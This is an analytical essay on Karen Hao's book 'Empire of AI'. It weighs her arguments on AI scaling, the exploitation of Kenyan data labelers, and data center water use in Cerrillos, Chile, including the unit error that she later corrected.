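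Hao says that when OpenAI made its bet, researchers were getting good results from small, carefully cleaned datasets, and the field was moving toward "tiny AI." That was one direction among several. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT. Hao says a company like Google would scale up because it already had huge amounts of data and computing hardware from its advertising business, and because expensive models keep out competitors who have neither. This is a good explanation, but it makes OpenAI's decision less important. If the incentives were that strong, some other company would probably have scaled up a few years later, with or without Altman. Altman's role can explain why OpenAI scaled up first and raised so much money, but not why companies run by people who dislike him followed the same path.

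Hao's best evidence that there was an alternative to betting on scale is DeepSeek, a Chinese model that caused a stock market panic in January 2025. She told Democracy Now! that its makers, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, matched American models with about a hundredth of the computing resources, and that training cost around $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. Even so, DeepSeek showed that American companies were using more compute than their results required.

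DeepSeek didn't show that compute had stopped mattering, because rich companies can use a better technique too, and one with a hundred times as many chips can apply it at a hundred times the scale. DeepSeek was also a very large general-purpose model trained on trillions of words, so it is evidence for efficiency but offers little support for the small, specialized systems Hao prefers.

### AI progress since the interview

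In June 2025 Hao told *Tech Won't Save Us* that OpenAI had "run out of their scaling rope" and that models still broke down at mathematics and physics while companies pretended to be making huge gains. She was wrong about where the models were heading. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025 François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the ARC Prize, which organizes the test, as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

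Mathematics has changed even more. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps its most famous open problem, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The same month, OpenAI settled how many operations the standard linear-circuit model needs to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) notes that the result has a machine-checked proof.

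Hao also objects more generally to claims of progress. She told Drilled that outsiders can't audit what companies say their models can do without knowing what data they trained on and how they tested them. This is a problem for benchmarks, because a model may have seen the answers in training and the test setup can greatly affect its score. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, the same Astra model scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. But the objection doesn't apply to a new proof, because no training data contained a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, and anyone with the right software can check the proof without OpenAI's cooperation.

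This doesn't show that scaling alone was enough. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. They also let models use more compute before answering. Some of the gains come from surprisingly simple tricks. Brockman says that two years ago people would have thought a model needed to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but letting it write notes for itself has gone "unreasonably far."

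The researchers who doubted in 2025 that existing techniques would lead to AGI may have been right that the field needed new ones. But Hao was wrong to infer that progress was running out. Companies found new techniques and also kept scaling. Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation.

### The case for smaller systems

Hao wants people to keep building AI, but as systems that each do a defined job. Her standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind said in 2020 that training it took the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. Hao also points to Climate Change AI, a nonprofit whose researchers list problems that AI could help with, such as predicting the weather and fitting more renewable energy into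 the grid. She says none of the techniques on the list involve large generative models.

Hao argues that a system with a narrow job costs less and is easier to use well and make safe. OpenAI researchers told her that they couldn't anticipate how people would misuse a model that does everything, so they had to release it and fix the problems afterward. The builders of a narrow system can work out most of the ways it might fail before anyone uses it. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and nothing since 2025 counts against it.

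To build a specialized system, someone has to know in advance what the job is and have the data for it. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent half a century working out in laboratories, and few problems have a comparable dataset. General models are useful partly because nobody has to specify the task beforehand. A company that wanted to prove an open theorem, fix a bug and translate a contract would need three specialized systems, and it might not have thought to build the one for theorems.

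Stronger general models also leave open Hao's question about who benefits. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a great achievement, but it doesn't show whether a new data center was worth it for the town where it was built. An $852 billion valuation doesn't show that either, since it measures what investors expect to earn.

OpenAI is moving further from what Hao recommends. It canceled Sora, its video generator, to concentrate its resources, and Brockman says the aim is "one AGI, one system, one unified stack." In principle, governments and universities could pay for more systems like AlphaFold while OpenAI builds more systems like Astra. But both efforts need skilled researchers, and Hao complains that the large companies have already hired most of them.

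## The comparison with empires: data workers, land and water

Hao calls AI companies empires because of how they get the resources that scaling requires and how they justify taking them. The idea appeared earlier in her MIT Technology Review series AI Colonialism, which drew on cases such as face recognition companies rushing to South Africa to collect pictures of Black faces while critics were attacking their software for working badly on dark skin. She told Hendrix that she used to apply the comparison to the whole industry. In the book she treats each company as its own empire, because each justifies itself by pointing to a worse one, as the old empires did.

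### The four parallels

Hao told The Intercept that AI companies resemble empires in four ways. Empires take resources that aren't theirs, and she thinks AI companies do the same when they train image generators on photos that people once put on Flickr, or language models on writing the companies haven't paid for. (The Intercept is in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.) Copying a photo doesn't deprive its owner of it, as seizing a physical object would, but an illustrator can lose commissions to a generator trained on her drawings.

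Empires also grew rich by paying workers little or nothing. Hao's examples from the AI industry are data workers in Kenya and Venezuela. Venezuelans took up the work during an economic collapse, some for a couple of dollars a day.

Hao's comparison also covers control of knowledge. She says that most AI researchers either work for the companies or depend on their money, which distorts what they study, and that the companies censor inconvenient results. The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team. She left in 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Hao didn't give The Intercept a figure for "most." She also goes too far in concluding that nobody has a true scientific picture of what AI can do. Outsiders can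 test a released model, and much of the research on AI's water use comes from universities and a national laboratory.

Finally, empires claimed to be civilizing the people they ruled. AI companies similarly promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and they portray a rival as evil, once Google and now China. Through its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI offers to install its hardware and software abroad as "democratic AI," so that China doesn't install an authoritarian kind. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao objected that there is nothing democratic about a company that never asks the public how to develop the technology or where to put the data centers.

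### Violence, consent and pay

Colonial empires conquered territory and killed people who resisted. In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that AI companies aren't engaged in "the same overt violence and brutality" but still seize precious resources. Democracy Now! read out the passage when it interviewed her.

In *Too early to tell*, a mostly admiring review of the book, Dessewffy takes Hao to be describing economic, technological and cultural power rather than political rule. He complains that her only explicit historical parallel, the British East India Company, is sketchy. She gave Hendrix a little more detail, saying that the company started with trade that generally benefited both sides, used its economic leverage to gain political leverage, and ended up ruling India with the British crown behind it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a company that pays for things can't become an empire.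 But her account leaves out the company's own army, which was at one time larger than Britain's. OpenAI has no army, so the parallel fits the East India Company's early, commercial stage much better than its later rule.

Whether data workers consent is harder to judge. Nobody has to apply for a data-labeling job, and Dessewffy points out that the poverty that pushes people to take one is older than the AI industry. He thinks the industry exploits these inequalities and sometimes makes them worse, but that the work also gives people some limited but real agency. Hao's reply, in effect, is that the pay gap has no justification. She told Hendrix that only ideology explains why a researcher's work is worth a million dollars and a data worker's is worth $2 an hour.

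A more ordinary explanation for the pay gap, though not one that makes it fair, is that OpenAI can replace a labeler in Nairobi much more easily than a leading researcher. A job can be better than the alternatives and still be exploitative if the employer could easily pay more and pays less only because the workers are poor.

For contrast, Hao describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted software to transcribe old recordings. The station first asked its community whether people wanted the tool. When they said yes, it explained how it would use and guard their recordings, and they donated a couple of hundred hours of speech within days. It would be hard to ask everyone who has ever written something on the internet, but much easier to ask a town's residents before building a data center there.

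Some workers make the colonial comparison themselves. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a gathering of data workers in Nairobi where a speaker named Angela recalled that a British company had once run the country. "We are just products, part of their operation," she said of data workers now.

### Data workers in Kenya

Before OpenAI could sell a chatbot to the public, it needed a filter to stop the model from producing abusive text. The filter had to learn from labeled examples, so OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, to label text. Some of the text came from the worst parts of the internet, and OpenAI prompted its own models to generate the rest. Workers read each passage and recorded whether it was sexual or violent, how graphic it was, and whether it involved abuse or children.

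Mophat Okinyi, whom Hao interviewed for the book, worked on the sexual content team and had a quota of 15,000 pieces a month. Over 22 eight-hour working days, that is more than one a minute. He told her that he began to lose his sense of self, and his wife left him and took his stepdaughter.

Perrigo (2023) broke the story in TIME with *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The lowest-paid workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's summary of his investigation. A researcher who earns $1 million for 2,000 hours of work makes $500 an hour, at least 250 times as much as any of them.

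Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed Kenyan workers had helped build the filter. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Hao recalls that when she covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told her the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. That reason might explain why somebody had to read the text, but it doesn't explain the workers' wage.

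Sama later began a trial project to label images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States, and soon canceled all its work for the company. Sama said it was worried about the content, but Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that employees heard the reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

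The Facebook work also led to the main legal fights. A former moderator sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, claiming that their job ads were misleading and gave no warning of what the job involved, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama said it took the case seriously. If the claim is true, it weakens the argument that the workers consented, because they didn't know what they were agreeing to. In April 2026 a Kenyan employment court ruled for 187 former Facebook moderators in a case against Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). Those moderators didn't build OpenAI's filter, but they did similar work for the same employer as the people who did.

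The same month, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Defenders of the industry could argue, with some justification, that this is what happens when activists attack an employer in a poor country, since 1,108 people lost jobs that many of them presumably needed. The layoffs also show how little power the workers have, because a client can take its contract elsewhere and they usually can't follow it.

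The work continues. Koebler found in early 2026 that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi, including his Uber driver, had done data labeling or content moderation or knew someone who had. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a labeling company. He then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with lonely people while posing as a chatbot persona, switching characters according to an algorithm. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements. Workers often still earn just a few dollars a day. The labor part of Hao's case has held up well, although testimony like Okinyi's and Asia's can't show how many data workers suffer such serious harm.

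### Google's data center in Cerrillos

Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. Chile privatized most of its water during the dictatorship, but Cerrillos still gets its water from a public utility. In 2019, when Chile was nine years into a severe drought, Google applied to build a data center in Cerrillos. Members of MOSACAT, a local water group, read all 347 pages of the company's environmental filing and found that the center could draw 169 liters of drinking water a second.

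The activists knocked on doors, handed out flyers and asked what the community would get in return. They told Hao they believed Google would pay taxes where its offices were registered, so none of the money would reach them. Google sent representatives from California who spoke only English. The Chilean government eventually set up meetings between residents, companies and officials. A court ordered Google to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer, and Google paused the project and then dropped it, according to an article by WIRED's Molly Taft that Undark republished, so the center never used any of the water.

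### The error and the two corrections

Hao's book wrongly said that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos. She repeated the claim to Hendrix on 23 May 2025 and to Democracy Now! on 4 June.

The mistake began with a government document that listed residents' water use in 2019 as 5,097,946.72 liters. The unit should have been cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. As printed, the figure meant that each resident used about 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass of water. With the right unit, it comes to about 159 liters a day, which is plausible.

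Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, noticed the problem six months after the book was published. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), he guessed correctly that somebody had confused liters with cubic meters. Hao replied that the number had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the utility whether the units were wrong and got no answer, but other journalists and organizations had backed up the figure, so she used it. Dividing it by the population would have shown that it couldn't be right.

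To her credit, she investigated again and published a correction on 17 December. In it, Hao (2025) explains that 169 liters a second is 5,329,584,000 liters a year, and that the residents used 5,097,946,720. The book now says that the center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos." Masley's estimate was much lower, about 22% of the city's use.

| Calculation | Data center, liters a year | Population, liters a year | Ratio |
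|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's original | 5.33 billion | 5.10 million | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion | 5.10 billion | 1.045 |
| Masley's estimate | 1.62 billion | 7.33 billion | 0.22 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from different estimates of the data center's water use. Hao used the most water that Google would have had permission to draw, about 3.9 million gallons a day. Masley assumed about 1 million, because Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used only about a fifth of it. He then estimated that the Chilean center would add 3 percent to demand on a water system serving about 650,000 people, which is as much as 19,500 people use, or 0.22 of 88,000.

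The lower draw alone would reduce Hao's ratio to about 0.32. The rest of the difference arises because Hao counted only household water, while Masley divided the system's whole supply, apparently including water for businesses, among the people it serves. Masley also made a small error in his post by giving a million gallons a day as 1.77 billion liters a year. The correct figure is about 1.4 billion, which would lower his ratio to about 0.19.

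Hao refuses to discount Google's figure because, she argues, scientists haven't agreed on how much to discount it for a center that doesn't exist yet, and companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, when it sought 48 percent more. "Could use" is accurate, but readers will probably take the number as a forecast, and it is too high for one. The Google data center that uses the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to Undark. A center that used that much in Cerrillos would need about 73 percent as much water as the residents use at home. Masley's estimate relies heavily on one site in Oregon, so it could easily be too low, and even he calls an extra 3 percent significant. In a drought, the maximum also matters more than the yearly average, since data centers need the most cooling in hot weather.

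### Masley's other objections

Hao's second correction concerned her book's claim that AI could "consume" between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The numbers came from a study by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, where they refer to withdrawal, the amount that data centers and power plants take from a source. Most of that water is returned. Consumption, the water that evaporates, is about 9 percent of the total in the study. The passage also emphasized drinking water, but Masley calculated that only about 3 percent of the total would be drinkable. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that some of the water goes to generating electricity. She told The Intercept, fairly, that water can come back hotter or more polluted, but withdrawal and consumption are still different quantities.

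Masley's remaining complaints are mostly about missing context. The book reports that Microsoft's data centers in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons, or 6 percent of the local district's water, in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. He replies that 14 acres of corn need about as much. That comparison isn't very helpful, because most Iowa corn gets its water from rain rather than the district's pipes. His criticism is stronger on Arizona, where the book describes a water crisis without specifying how much data centers contribute to it. He cites an estimate that data centers in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, would use 0.12 percent of the county's water in 2025, while golf courses use 3.8 percent.

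In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to reveal how much water a proposed Google data center would use. Daniel Pena, a researcher, sued successfully for the figure, which was 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Masley estimates that normal use would have been about 0.3 percent of the local system's supply. The full 2 million gallons would have been about 1.5 percent. Because Pena had to sue to get the figure, the case supports Hao's complaint about secrecy better than her complaint about water. Google later switched the design to waterless cooling and cut the center to a third of its size.

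Hao corrected the two big errors and attributed most of the other disagreements to philosophical differences. Masley praised how directly she dealt with him. He sees a data center as a simple trade in which a country gives up some water and gets an industry it can tax. Hao cares more about who agrees to the trade and who gets the money. If the activists in Cerrillos were right about the taxes, Chile might have gained from the data center while the people who shared their water with it didn't.

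### National and local water use

Researchers who study the question give a less dramatic answer than the book did. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that water for AI isn't a near-term nationwide crisis in the United States, but that data centers will be a big problem in places already short of water. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computing's resource use for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, thinks people tend to exaggerate the problem, but that each project needs its own assessment. He is also increasingly convinced that water used by power plants shouldn't count toward a data center's total, because other industries' totals don't usually include it. Without that water, the Riverside figure would be much smaller.

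Hao has also made a local argument about water, which is stronger than her global one. Citing a Bloomberg analysis, she told Democracy Now! that two-thirds of new data centers are going into water-scarce areas. That figure doesn't measure how much water they use. Companies can cool them with less water by using more electricity, which can mean more emissions. Residents may struggle to find out which option a company has chosen. A city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid disclosing Google's water use, which it called a trade secret.

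None of this gives individuals much reason to worry about their own chatbot use. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says the researcher behind the popular claim that one prompt uses a bottle of water no longer believes it, and that current models probably use about a thirtieth as much.

### Land, power and the ability to refuse

Hao's case about land and electricity is independent of the Cerrillos figure. She told The Intercept that Altman's goal for 2033, at a price he puts at $10 trillion, is data centers with a total capacity of 250 gigawatts. That is roughly 45 times New York City's average power use of about 5.5 gigawatts. An OpenAI employee told her that the company was running out of land and power in the United States, and she gives this as the reason for its deals in the Middle East.

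Some of Hao's examples from the United States fit her argument about consent better than Cerrillos does. Meta entered New Mexico under the name Greater Kudu LLC, and she says residents learned who was behind it only after the deal had closed. People can't agree to a project if they don't know who is building it. In Memphis, according to Hao, Elon Musk's company powered its Colossus supercomputer with around 35 unlicensed gas turbines, in an area that already had bad air. People living nearby can't avoid breathing the exhaust, whether or not they agreed to the turbines.

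In Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, Hao says that protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centers in 2025, with opposition from across the political spectrum. She hopes that enough pressure will force AI companies to stop being empires and shrink into ordinary businesses. But colonial subjects, such as those of the East India Company, rarely had courts and elected officials who could stop a project like this, so her own evidence of successful resistance counts against the comparison with empires.
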